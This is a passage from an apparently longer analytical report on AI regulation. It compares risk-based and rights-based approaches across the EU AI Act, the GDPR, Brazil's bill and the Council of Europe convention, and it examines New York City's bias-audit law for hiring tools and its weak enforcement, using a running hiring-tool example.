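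Industry's role may explain some of the emphasis. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups. The study analyses reports rather than laws. Its coding scheme also divided the subject into benefits and risks, so the finding that committees rarely considered refusing AI is stronger evidence of a risk-mitigation outlook than the scores are. Some committees, such as Vermont's, advised against any new rules, while the one in Texas proposed mandatory assessments for high-risk AI.

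### Why the approach spread

One common explanation is that companies selling into the EU have to follow its rules anyway and would like other countries to have the same ones. This may matter later, but because of the EU's 2026 delay, no company has yet had to build its business around the high-risk duties. Amazon's cloud division argues that differences between countries' rules discourage investment in AI and that regulation should build on international standards, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*. However, a company could want common standards without wanting the AI Act's tiers.

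The availability of a detailed template explains more of the spread of risk tiers. From April 2021, any legislator could borrow from the Commission's draft, and Colorado, South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil all produced something similar within a few years. They copied selectively, often keeping the lists of important uses. South Korea and Colorado left out the bans and the product-style checks before sale. Canada's directive arrived at risk levels without the template.

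The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's retreat to wider fears of overregulation, and cites the EU's agreement to delay the AI Act as another sign of those fears. The EU agreement cannot have prompted Colorado's retreat, because it came in May 2026, after Colorado's working group had produced its plan. The two governments were probably reacting to similar complaints about cost and complexity.

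Shared standards help explain why risk-management duties are similar across countries. NIST, ISO and the OECD all describe a cycle of identifying, measuring and reducing risks, which lawmakers can borrow. But NIST's framework has no tiers, so such standards don't explain well why some laws divide AI into categories.

The looseness of the term "risk-based" best explains why the approach seems to be everywhere. It can describe Canada's points system, South Korea's ten areas, Vietnam's concern for national security and a voluntary guide with no categories. Migineishvili and colleagues found state committees using "high-risk" without defining it. A government can easily adopt these terms and keep using them after it has dropped the duties attached to them.

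Nobody appears to have published a sound count of how many AI laws are risk-based compared with other types. The number of AI-related laws in American states rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, but this total does not separate risk-based laws from others. A count based on Gutiérrez's nine approaches would not help, because it would include the AI Act five times.

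## The rights objection and rights-based regulation, from 2021

Human rights groups objected to risk tiers before the EU had adopted any. In early 2021, while the European Commission was still drafting the AI Act, the digital rights organisation Access Now published *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. In it, Hidvegi, Leufer and Massé (2021) accept that risk assessment works when a company weighs dangers to its own operations. But they argue that a law that sorts AI by risk has companies weigh their plans against other people's rights, which companies have an interest in undervaluing. They call rights "non-negotiable" and want the law to protect them whatever the level of risk.

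One of their examples is software that guesses a person's gender from facial features. Many people consider it trivial, so it could easily end up in a low tier, but it systematically misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people. They also think a high-risk tier is too lenient for some uses, such as facial recognition in public places, because calling these risky implies that safeguards could make them acceptable.

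Leufer and Hidvegi returned to the subject in May 2024, weeks before the EU signed the Act, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They contrast the Act with the GDPR, which they regard as rights-based, and argue that the move to a risk-based approach weakens the protection of human rights. Campaigners have since made a similar complaint about general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticises a draft of the EU's code of practice for these models because it would sharply limit how far developers must reduce risks to human rights.

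### The argument in steps

The objection has four steps:

1. Everyone has fundamental rights, for example to privacy and equal treatment.
2. Nobody may trade one person's rights for benefits to a company or to society.
3. Risk tiers make that trade, because legislators exempt a system from strict duties when they expect too little harm to justify the cost.
4. Protection should therefore not depend on a system's tier.

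As stated, step 2 is legally wrong. Most rights allow exceptions, but a few, such as freedom from torture, do not. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. When the retail chain reads applicants' employment histories, it interferes with their right to data protection, but it could hardly recruit anyone without reading them.

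A more defensible version of step 2 is that anyone who limits a right must be able to justify the limit to the person affected, and must never infringe the core of the right. Gasiola and colleagues, who defend the Act's use of risk, accept the second requirement. In their view, harm to the core of a right always outweighs the system's purpose, which can justify a ban.

Even this weaker version is hard to reconcile with tiers, because legislators set a tier in advance for a whole class of systems and nobody has to justify it to any particular person. Ebers makes the related point that risk analysis tends to focus on the average citizen and on trade-offs for society as a whole, so it may dismiss even an immense harm to one individual.

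In the earlier example, the hiring tool wrongly rejected 220 of 10,000 good candidates but passed its final test, because 2.2 percent is below the company's limit of 3 percent. Suppose 50 of the 220 had used a file format that the tool misreads, and the tool rejected everyone who used that format. The tool would still pass, but a right to human review would give each of the 50 a way to correct the mistake.

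Step 3 also needs correcting. A system in a low tier escapes most of the AI Act's duties, but discrimination law and the GDPR still apply to it. The simple program that rejects everyone with a gap in employment does not count as AI under the Act, yet the people it rejects have the same rights under the GDPR as those rejected by the hiring tool. They mostly lose evidence, because nobody has to keep the logs, test results and documentation that might help them prove a violation. That can still be a serious loss, since they may be unable to enforce their rights without it.

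Access Now proposed a human rights impact assessment for every AI system in the public and private sectors. Anyone wanting to develop or use a system would have to show that it did not violate human rights. Access Now would still keep some risk assessment, which could then help decide what should follow. But a full assessment of every spam filter and computer game would have much the same problem as the Commission's option 4, which would have put the same heavy duties on all AI.

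Individual claims avoid most of this cost, because a company only has to act when somebody makes a claim. If 450 of the chain's 9,000 rejected applicants asked for a human review and each review took 20 minutes, recruiters would spend 150 hours a year on them. A company that makes computer games would receive very few such requests.

### How data protection law combines rights and risk

Both sides of this debate cite the GDPR. Access Now considers it a rights-based law with a few provisions on risk, and says many in industry have claimed that it establishes a risk-based approach.

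The EU's data protection authorities had already explained how rights and a risk-based approach fit together in 2014, while legislators were still negotiating the GDPR. In its *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection legal frameworks* (2014), their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, complained that people were "increasingly and wrongly" presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights. In the authorities' view, people's rights to see, correct or erase their data, and basic principles such as collecting no more data than necessary, must be just as strong when the risk is low. Only the work an organisation does to ensure and demonstrate compliance should vary with risk.

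A café owner with five CVs on a laptop and a retail chain with 10,000 applications both owe each applicant a copy of their data, but the chain needs far more documentation and security. In its guidance *Risk based approach*, the Irish Data Protection Commission tells organisations to consider the complexity and scale of their data processing and the sensitivity of the data.

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. According to IAPP's *What's new in the WP29 guidelines on DPIAs*, the organisation describes what it will do with the data and why, assesses whether this is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks, and lists its safeguards. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. Gauci (2025), in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, considers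 this pause meaningful because an outside authority can stop the plan.

The 2014 statement also separates risks from benefits. An organisation's interest in using the data does not affect how large the risk is, and counts only in a separate test of whether the use is lawful. The chain could not use the money its tool saves as a reason to call the tool low-risk.

The authorities' scheme meets much of Access Now's objection without giving up risk assessment, because the rights apply to everyone and only the compliance work varies. The AI Act, by contrast, contains detailed duties for each tier but, by Ebers's count, only two "rudimentary" individual rights, to complain to an authority (Article 85) and to receive an explanation (Article 86).

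### What a rights-based AI law contains

The best-known American proposal was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. It set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. The last principle was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a human who can fix problems. The Blueprint had no legal force, so people could not sue under it. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Blueprint is now only an archived document.

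Brazil's bill, which is still before the lower house, would make similar ideas enforceable. The Senate's version gives everyone affected by AI certain rights regardless of the system's risk, including the rights to know that they are dealing with AI and not to be discriminated against. But it reserves the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review mainly for people affected by high-risk systems. Some rights therefore depend on the system's risk tier, even though Gutiérrez classifies the bill as rights-based. The drafters may have wanted to avoid making companies explain every minor decision, such as a film recommendation.

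The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that people can obtain information about AI systems that significantly affect their rights, challenge the resulting decisions and complain to an authority. The convention also requires risk and impact assessments, and asks countries to consider whether to ban some uses. It binds governments, so an applicant rejected by the retail chain could not rely on it directly against the chain. Governments can choose how to deal with private companies that are not acting for the state.

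Together, these texts and the GDPR contain seven main kinds of protection. The table shows how each applies to an applicant the hiring tool has rejected.

| Protection | What the applicant would get | Nearest rule in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Knowledge that software scores applications | GDPR, and the AI Act once its high-risk rules start |
| Explanation | The main reasons for the rejection | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 |
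| Contest | A chance to correct wrong data and dispute the result | GDPR, Articles 16 and 22 |
| Human review | A fresh look by a recruiter who can overrule the tool | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Complaint | A public authority to turn to | GDPR, Article 77; AI Act, Article 85 |
| Collective action | A non-profit group that can act for many applicants | GDPR, Article 80 |
| Ban | No contact with the tool, if no safeguard could make it acceptable | AI Act, Article 5, which does not cover this tool |

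Article 22 of the GDPR should be the most useful of these for the 9,000 applicants rejected automatically. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the applicant has explicitly consented, but even then the chain must let applicants ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

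The weak point is the word "solely". If a recruiter spent ten seconds approving each of the 9,000 rejections, the work would take 25 hours, and the chain could say that a human had made every decision. Data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, but an applicant cannot easily find out how long the recruiter looked at their application.

Article 86 of the AI Act helps here because it also covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of a system's output. The chain would have to explain the tool's role in its decision and the decision's main elements. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If a listed system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exception, the right disappears along with the high-risk duties. This is the kind of dependence on risk tiers that Access Now objected to.

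None of these claims entitles the applicant to a job, or even an interview. A recruiter can reread the application and reject it again for a better reason.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU AI Act's main attempt to bring rights into its risk-based approach is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to complete one before first using most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It also requires one from any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council would therefore have to complete an assessment for a hiring tool that a retail chain could use without one.

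*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the assessment contains. The council would describe how it will use the tool, how often and for how long, and who is likely to be affected. It would identify the specific harms these people could suffer, describe how staff will oversee the tool, and plan what to do if the harms occur, including how to handle complaints.

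The council then sends the results to the authority that supervises AI products, using a questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office must design (SpringLex, 2024). If the council's data protection impact assessment covers some of the same issues, the new assessment only has to complement it. According to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, the 2026 amendment postponed this duty along with the other high-risk duties, and the AI Office is still working on the questionnaire. FRA, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, has called for clear and consistent guidance on how to do these assessments. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes a model template.

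Gauci mainly objects that the council does not need anyone's approval. Under Article 27, it only has to notify the authority before carrying on, whereas the GDPR requires an organisation to consult a regulator before starting if a high risk remains after safeguards. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand documents and ask for tests of a system, but Gauci finds no tribunal that could stop the system on rights grounds alone. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter published by Cambridge, similarly finds that the Act leaves critical tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or effective means of redress.

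Gauci compares the AI Act with two other kinds of EU law. Environmental law requires an assessment in which the public can take part before a developer gets permission for a large construction project. Money-laundering law requires banks to assess their own risks, keep records and report suspicious activity. Gauci places the Act closer to money-laundering law, since providers do most of the assessment within their own quality systems and the public sees only a summary.

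This may understate the supervisors' powers. The Act lets market surveillance authorities order changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights. Nobody knows yet how readily they will use this power, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Using it also requires an official to decide to act, whereas a right to human review would let the applicant start the process.

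### Whether anyone can grade an interference with rights

An impact assessment is based on the assumption that some effects on rights are worse than others. Ebers doubts this, following the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who argue that violations of fundamental rights cannot be ranked from trivial to serious. In their view, an activity is either lawful or unlawful, so even a small breach of discrimination law is illegal.

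*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing very large online platforms and search engines, avoids the problem by grading the interference instead of the violation. An interference is any action that limits a right, and it becomes a violation only if it has no adequate justification. Reading an applicant's CV is a slight interference with privacy. Reading their private messages is a severe one, though an employer investigating a serious crime might conceivably justify it. Whether someone broke the law is still a yes-or-no question, but judges need to know how severe the interference was to answer it. Gasiola and colleagues cite rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that weigh seriousness in this way.

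Severity still has no common unit of measurement, though money can measure it for some rights. Gasiola and colleagues cite an EU court's order that the Commission pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. But there is no set price for freedom of expression or a fair trial. In *Assessing (the severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) propose judging severity by objective factors, the real effects on people's lives, and how those affected perceive the interference.

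Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences with rights from mild to severe without assigning them numerical values. Each court decision that one right outweighs another adds to the ranking. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* goes further and combines a questionnaire with a matrix that turns effects on particular rights into numbers.

Such numbers can easily be misleading. Suppose one system has a 10 percent chance of causing a severe interference, and another a 40 percent chance of causing a mild one. If mild, moderate and severe count as 1, 2 and 3, multiplying by probability gives the first system 0.3 and the second 0.4, so the second looks riskier. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, the first system gets 10 and the second still gets 0.4, so the first looks riskier. Both scales put the grades in the same order, so knowing that order isn't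 enough to determine which scale is right.

Ferrigno and colleagues propose a non-numerical method that starts with a general scenario, such as AI in recruitment, and narrows it to specific ones, such as automatic rejection of warehouse applicants. For each scenario, the assessor identifies the legal duties that apply and the rights that the system would promote or harm. Where rights conflict, the assessor decides which has priority, and revises the conclusion if new facts emerge. Lawyers already reason in a similar way. Two assessors might disagree and have no calculation to settle the matter, but a calculation based on an arbitrary scale would not settle it any better.

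### Whether European rights are an illusion

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, question whether the EU has ever regulated technology through rights. Most legal scholars, most prominently Anu Bradford, describe European technology law as a defence of fundamental rights, and some conclude that the United States should adopt parts of it. Mei and Sag argue that EU legislators use rights as tools for managing risk and keeping a union of many countries stable. They test this by comparing EU and American rules on privacy, cybersecurity, health care, employment and misinformation.

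The comparison works best for misinformation, where American law, rather than EU law, puts an individual right ahead of risk management. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most false speech, which severely limits what American legislators can do about AI-generated falsehoods, even when the danger is considerable. The EU requires platforms to reduce the risk and accepts some limits on expression as a result.

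Mei and Sag expect the most resistance to their argument on privacy, where it is weaker. They accept that the GDPR gives Europeans extensive rights and that authorities enforce them with large fines. They reply that these rights grew out of Europe's experience of the Gestapo and of surveillance in post-war Eastern Europe, and that their purpose is to contain the power of states and companies. This is a claim about why legislators created the rights, but an applicant who gets a human review under the GDPR has it whatever the legislators' motives were. Fear of another police state is also a fairly good reason to treat privacy as fundamental.

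Their argument is stronger against their main target, the idea that other countries should copy EU law because of its moral authority. They do not claim that the American approach is better.

The AI Act fits their thesis more closely than the GDPR does. Gauci, who builds on their work, observes that the Act's strongest duties are those an auditor can check, such as risk-management plans, technical documentation and conformity assessments. Gauci advises companies to treat the rights assessment as a record within their risk system rather than as a separate moral test.

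Other scholars think the two approaches have merged. Vargas and De Gregorio find that European risk regulation now relies less on scientific evidence and more on constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety law and rights protection, and warn that it can fail if it does not account for the differences between them. In the hiring tool example, a safety engineer would ask whether a 2.2 percent error rate is acceptable, while a human rights lawyer would want to know what happened to each of the 220 people affected.

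### How often people use their rights

Rights that individuals must enforce themselves protect only those who use them. In a Eurobarometer survey in 2019, a year after the GDPR took effect, fewer than one in five Europeans said they had used their right to see the data an organisation held on them, and even fewer said they had used their right to a say in automated decisions. Many of the others may have had no reason to use these rights, so the survey does not show how many people with a good claim failed to make one.

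Many probably would, because a rejected applicant has to notice that software was involved, suspect a mistake, know which right applies and think the effort worthwhile. An award like the €400 in the data transfer case would not pay for much of a lawyer's time. Applicants also do not see one another's applications, so they can rarely tell whether the tool treated them worse than other people.

Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 candidates a year, and 5 percent of all rejected applicants ask for a human review. If those 200 are as likely to ask as the others, ten of them will. Even if recruiters correct all ten mistakes, 190 remain. A design rule that made the software company halve the tool's error rate would spare 100 people without any of them having to request a review.

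Collective action can narrow this gap. Mei and Sag mention that the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million in 2019 for telling users too little about targeted advertising. The case began with complaints from two non-profit groups, one of which acted for about 10,000 people. A single complaint can also reveal a fault that affects many others. If one of the 50 applicants whose file format the software misread got a proper explanation, the software company could correct the error for all of them.

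## Who bears the harm and who decides what counts as risk

Individual rights help people who notice a mistake and complain about it, but they don't determine how a regulator should treat errors that fall mostly on one group, or who should set the limits a tool must meet before anyone uses it.

### How totals hide who is hurt

Suppose 8,000 of the retail chain's 10,000 applicants belong to group A and 2,000 to group B. The hiring tool wrongly rejects 4 percent of group A and 12 percent of group B. That makes 320 errors in group A and 240 in group B, or 560 in all, so the overall error rate is 5.6 percent. Group B makes up 20 percent of the applicants but suffers about 43 percent of the errors.

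A regulator who looks only at total harm may also prefer a fix that makes the imbalance worse, for example when the software company can afford to halve the error rate for only one of the two groups.

| | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Total | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 320 | 240 | 560 | 43 percent |
| Halve group A's error rate | 160 | 240 | 400 | 60 percent |
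| Halve group B's error rate | 320 | 120 | 440 | 27 percent |

Helping group A prevents more errors because group A is larger. It also leaves applicants in group B with six times group A's error rate, up from three times.

Supporters of risk-based regulation can reply that a risk assessment can report results by group. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, and the software company in the earlier example set a separate limit on the gap between women and men. Reporting by group would reveal the problem here, so the objection applies to one way of measuring risk, not to the whole approach.

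But the software company needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and someone has to choose the groups. A tool with equal error rates for women and men, and for black and white applicants, may still wrongly reject black women more often than black men or white women. Someone also has to decide how large a gap in error rates is tolerable.

### Whether tiers reproduce inequality

Fry argues that risk tiers reproduce existing inequalities. Ranking harms requires judging which outcomes are worse, and people's judgements of risk depend on their circumstances. Experts have biases too. Fry therefore expects the tiers to reflect the priorities of people who already have power, and to miss harms those people have never experienced.

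Fry uses a 2023 taxonomy by Renee Shelby and colleagues to show what the tiers miss. The taxonomy sorts the social harms of algorithms into five kinds. Representational harms reinforce demeaning ideas about a group, as when a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returns pictures of black women. Allocative harms are unfair distributions of things like jobs and loans. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups, as when people have to change how they speak for speech recognition to work. The other two kinds are damage to relations between individuals and damage to society as a whole.

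The AI Act covers these harms unevenly. Its list of high-risk uses focuses on allocative harms, such as unfair decisions about jobs, education and public services. An ordinary image search or voice assistant is not on the list, even if it regularly demeans or fails a particular group. Fry adds that harm can spread from one kind of use to another. If search results lead people to see black women's hair as unprofessional, they can affect black women's careers even when no hiring tool is involved.

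This is good evidence that the list has gaps, but weaker evidence that inequality caused them. Legislators may have thought that losing a job is worse than seeing an insulting search result. The list also includes migration control and access to public benefits, where the people affected usually have little power. Fry acknowledges that evidence on how such laws work was scarce because governments had not yet fully implemented them.

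### Kaminski's "policy baggage"

Kaminski uses "policy baggage" for the problems that legislators import when they choose risk regulation. One is the assumption that people will use the technology, so the law should fix it. Engineers might spend months reducing the hiring tool's error rate for group B without anyone asking whether the chain should score applicants at all. The AI Act avoids this problem only where it bans a practice outright.

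Risk regulation also favours harms that officials can count. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. In hiring, testers can count wrongful rejections far more easily than they can measure a loss of dignity or privacy.

Experts may also make policy decisions that look technical, a problem the law professor Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". When American regulators used animal studies to set limits for carcinogens in food, they applied a factor of 100 to convert the results to humans. They had chosen this number largely by intuition, though it looked scientific.

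"Fairness" in AI raises the same problem. Some lawyers think the law should treat everyone identically, while others want it to take existing disadvantage into account. If the retail chain lowered the passing score for group B, the first camp would call this discrimination and the second might call it fair. Software tests can't settle this disagreement, but an engineer who chooses a measure of fairness has to take a side.

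Risk regulation often leaves injured people without compensation. Kaminski values lawsuits partly because regulators can learn about a new kind of harm from each case. Regulators can update their rules without lawsuits, but if they rely on companies for information instead, they may end up serving those companies' interests.

Some of this baggage is avoidable. Kaminski attributes part of it to legislators' habit of choosing the same few tools, and the AI Act's bans show that a risk-based law can include others. Contested decisions about fairness would also arise under other kinds of law. Under a rights-based law, for example, a judge would have to make them, but would normally hear both sides and publish reasons. An engineer at the software company has no duty to applicants to do either.

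### Who makes the decisions

Under the AI Act, most providers assess their own systems, even high-risk ones, so they make most of the judgments about risk. An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute argues that this relies too heavily on companies. It draws on the work of Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, regulation scholars who studied how companies and campaigners set standards for labour rights and the environment. They concluded that companies lack independence, have little expertise in questions of value and represent few people without an economic stake in them. Kenneth Bamberger adds that a company's routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants it to find. For instance, support staff might record one group's complaints as ordinary customer problems and never pass them to the people who assess risk.

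Other scholars, including Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, consider self-assessment the only realistic strategy, because companies have far more expertise and money than regulators do. The essay argues that companies' knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, since harm often depends on how other people use a product. The software company can measure how often the tool makes mistakes, but it may not know whether the chain's recruiters ever look at a low-scoring application.

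Private standards bodies make some of the remaining decisions. Kaminski objects that the AI Act leaves "big, complex, and contested policy decisions" to them. Voters did not choose the people who might decide how large a gap between two groups is acceptable. The objection is to these bodies' authority, so it would apply even if their committees were perfectly balanced.

Whether the committees favour industry depends on who sits on them and how they vote. The Knight essay notes that outside groups can take part in drafting standards under the Act. But a small charity would struggle to pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, as a large company can.

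### What employers did in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 provides some of the best evidence of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. The law has no risk tiers, but it covers the same kind of tool as the hiring example. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

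The auditor, who must be independent, calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and sex. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

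For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits in late 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

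These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email or hidden their audits where the students couldn't find them. Most importantly, an employer can decide that its tool is not covered. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's score, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

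The retail chain's tool would be covered because the chain rejects 9,000 people on their scores alone. Another employer could buy the same tool, give work experience as much weight as the score, and have no obligations to its applicants under this law. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

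Employers also had a reason not to publish. A poor ratio does not violate Local Law 144, but an applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Selective publication could explain the difference, although the study cannot prove this.

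The AI Act leaves less room for this. A provider that uses the Article 6(3) exception has to register its system, so authorities can see who has claimed it. The Act also places duties directly on software companies, whereas New York City regulates only employers, who often cannot obtain the data an auditor needs. But if a company wrongly concludes that its product is not on the high-risk list, authorities would have no record of that decision, as is the case with employers in New York.

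### What the audits left out

The New York audits are also a test of the reply that risk assessments can report results by group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. This is compatible with the low share that Wright and colleagues found, because each audit contains many ratios and the later collection was much larger.

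In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half of group A and 450 of the 1,000 applicants known to belong to group B. Group B's ratio, which is its selection rate divided by group A's, is 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. Suppose another 200 applicants did not state their group. If all 200 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's selection rate would be 450 out of 1,200, or 37.5 percent, and its ratio would fall to 0.75.

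When Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28 percent could have been. The true figure is unknown, but even under the milder assumption, considerable discrimination could be hidden.

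Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. If 150 of the retail chain's 10,000 applicants were Native American, the audit could omit their ratio. A few audits used data that were useless for other reasons. At least one used applicant scores from a random number generator, so its results could not show how the tool treats real people.

Even an audit with complete data can mislead if it measures something other than what the employer does. For tools that produce scores, New York's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 51 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B do, a ratio of 0.9. But the retail chain reads only the top 1,000 applications. If 860 of these came from group A and 140 from group B, the selection rates would be 10.75 and 7 percent, a ratio of 0.65.

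These failures come mostly from how New York designed its audits, and better rules could correct several of them. Reporting by group is therefore a fair answer in principle to the objection about how harm is distributed, but it fails if employers don't know their applicants' groups or auditors measure the wrong thing.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had waited for complaints, but when state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. The auditors also found at least 17 possible problems in 32 published bias audits in which the department had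 found only one.

DLA Piper reports that the department had not followed its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to train its staff and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had a new commissioner, more staff and more money. The department enforces many other laws, so the added staff and money may not go to enforcing the rules on hiring tools.

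New York City also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and a later state audit criticised it for this, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Proposed remedies and what they cost

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. The researchers had spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A public collection would solve both problems, but it would not include audits from employers who decide that the law does not apply to them.

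A more ambitious version would let the public comment on an assessment before a company uses the tool, as Americans can with environmental impact statements. Kaminski observes that people often cite this model in debates about AI but that few regulators propose it. Legislators could encourage companies to publish honest assessments by protecting them from lawsuits based on what they publish, but applicants would then lose some of their best evidence.

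Other proposals would give affected people a say earlier. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 federal bill, would have required companies to consult them during an impact assessment. The GDPR requires such consultation only "where appropriate", and official guidance accepts a simple survey. The Knight essay proposes that companies involve outsiders with relevant expertise in strategic decisions about which risks to reduce and how.

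Kaminski warns that consultation may overburden the communities most likely to suffer harm. If 50 employers each year asked the same disability organisation to spend five hours reading an assessment and three hours in a meeting, the work would take 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. Paying the organisation €40 an hour would cost €16,000, or only €320 per employer, but an organisation that depends on these fees may hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them. Public funding would avoid this conflict but shift the cost to taxpayers.

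When many employers buy the same software, consulting once per tool instead of once per employer would save much of the work. But it would miss differences in how employers use the software, such as the retail chain's decision to reject 9,000 people without reading their applications.

Independent audits need less from affected communities, but New York's experience shows that hiring an outside auditor is not enough. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Three firms produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

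Better audits would also require more personal data. The retail chain could fill the gaps by making every applicant state their race and sex, but this would intrude on their privacy. It could also expose them to bias. Wright and colleagues cite research in which employers' diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal information that then led to biased decisions.

None of these measures would stop an employer from using a tool that an audit had shown to be unfair. A regulator would need the power to block the tool. That power would also answer Kaminski's complaint that risk regulation assumes a technology will be used. Employers can also reject tools themselves, and one told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use automated tools for jobs in New York City.

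The effect of refusing the tool depends on what replaces it. If recruiters working alone wrongly rejected 6 percent of group A and 15 percent of group B, they would make 480 and 300 errors, and both groups would be worse off than with the tool. If recruiters wrongly rejected 5 percent of each group, they would make 400 errors in group A and 100 in group B, which is 80 more for group A and 140 fewer for group B than with the tool. A regulator would need to know the recruiters' error rates to tell these cases apart, but Wright and colleagues note that no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers.

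## Principles-based regulation, from 2019

Principles-based regulation states broad aims and leaves the detail to regulators or companies. For AI, much of it draws on a recommendation that the 36 members of the OECD and six other countries adopted in May 2019. Under its five principles, AI should promote inclusive growth and well-being, respect human-centred values and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it.

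The OECD recommendation is not legally binding, and its wording is general enough for very different governments to accept. A Philippine bill that Gutiérrez cites lists five principles that match the OECD's almost word for word and adds a sixth, trust.

### How a principle becomes a duty

Gutiérrez notes that a law containing only principles carries no penalties. If such a law required the retail chain to use AI fairly, the chain would decide for itself what that meant.

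A principle becomes a duty when someone with legal powers applies it. In the British model, the government says that AI should be fair, and the equality and data protection regulators explain what that means for hiring software under statutes they already enforce. The employer chooses how to comply, perhaps by comparing error rates for women and men or by having recruiters reread a sample of rejected applications. If the tool discriminates anyway, the principle gives neither the regulator nor the applicant a claim. They have to rely on the existing statutes, so the strength of the duty depends on those statutes.

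### The British white paper

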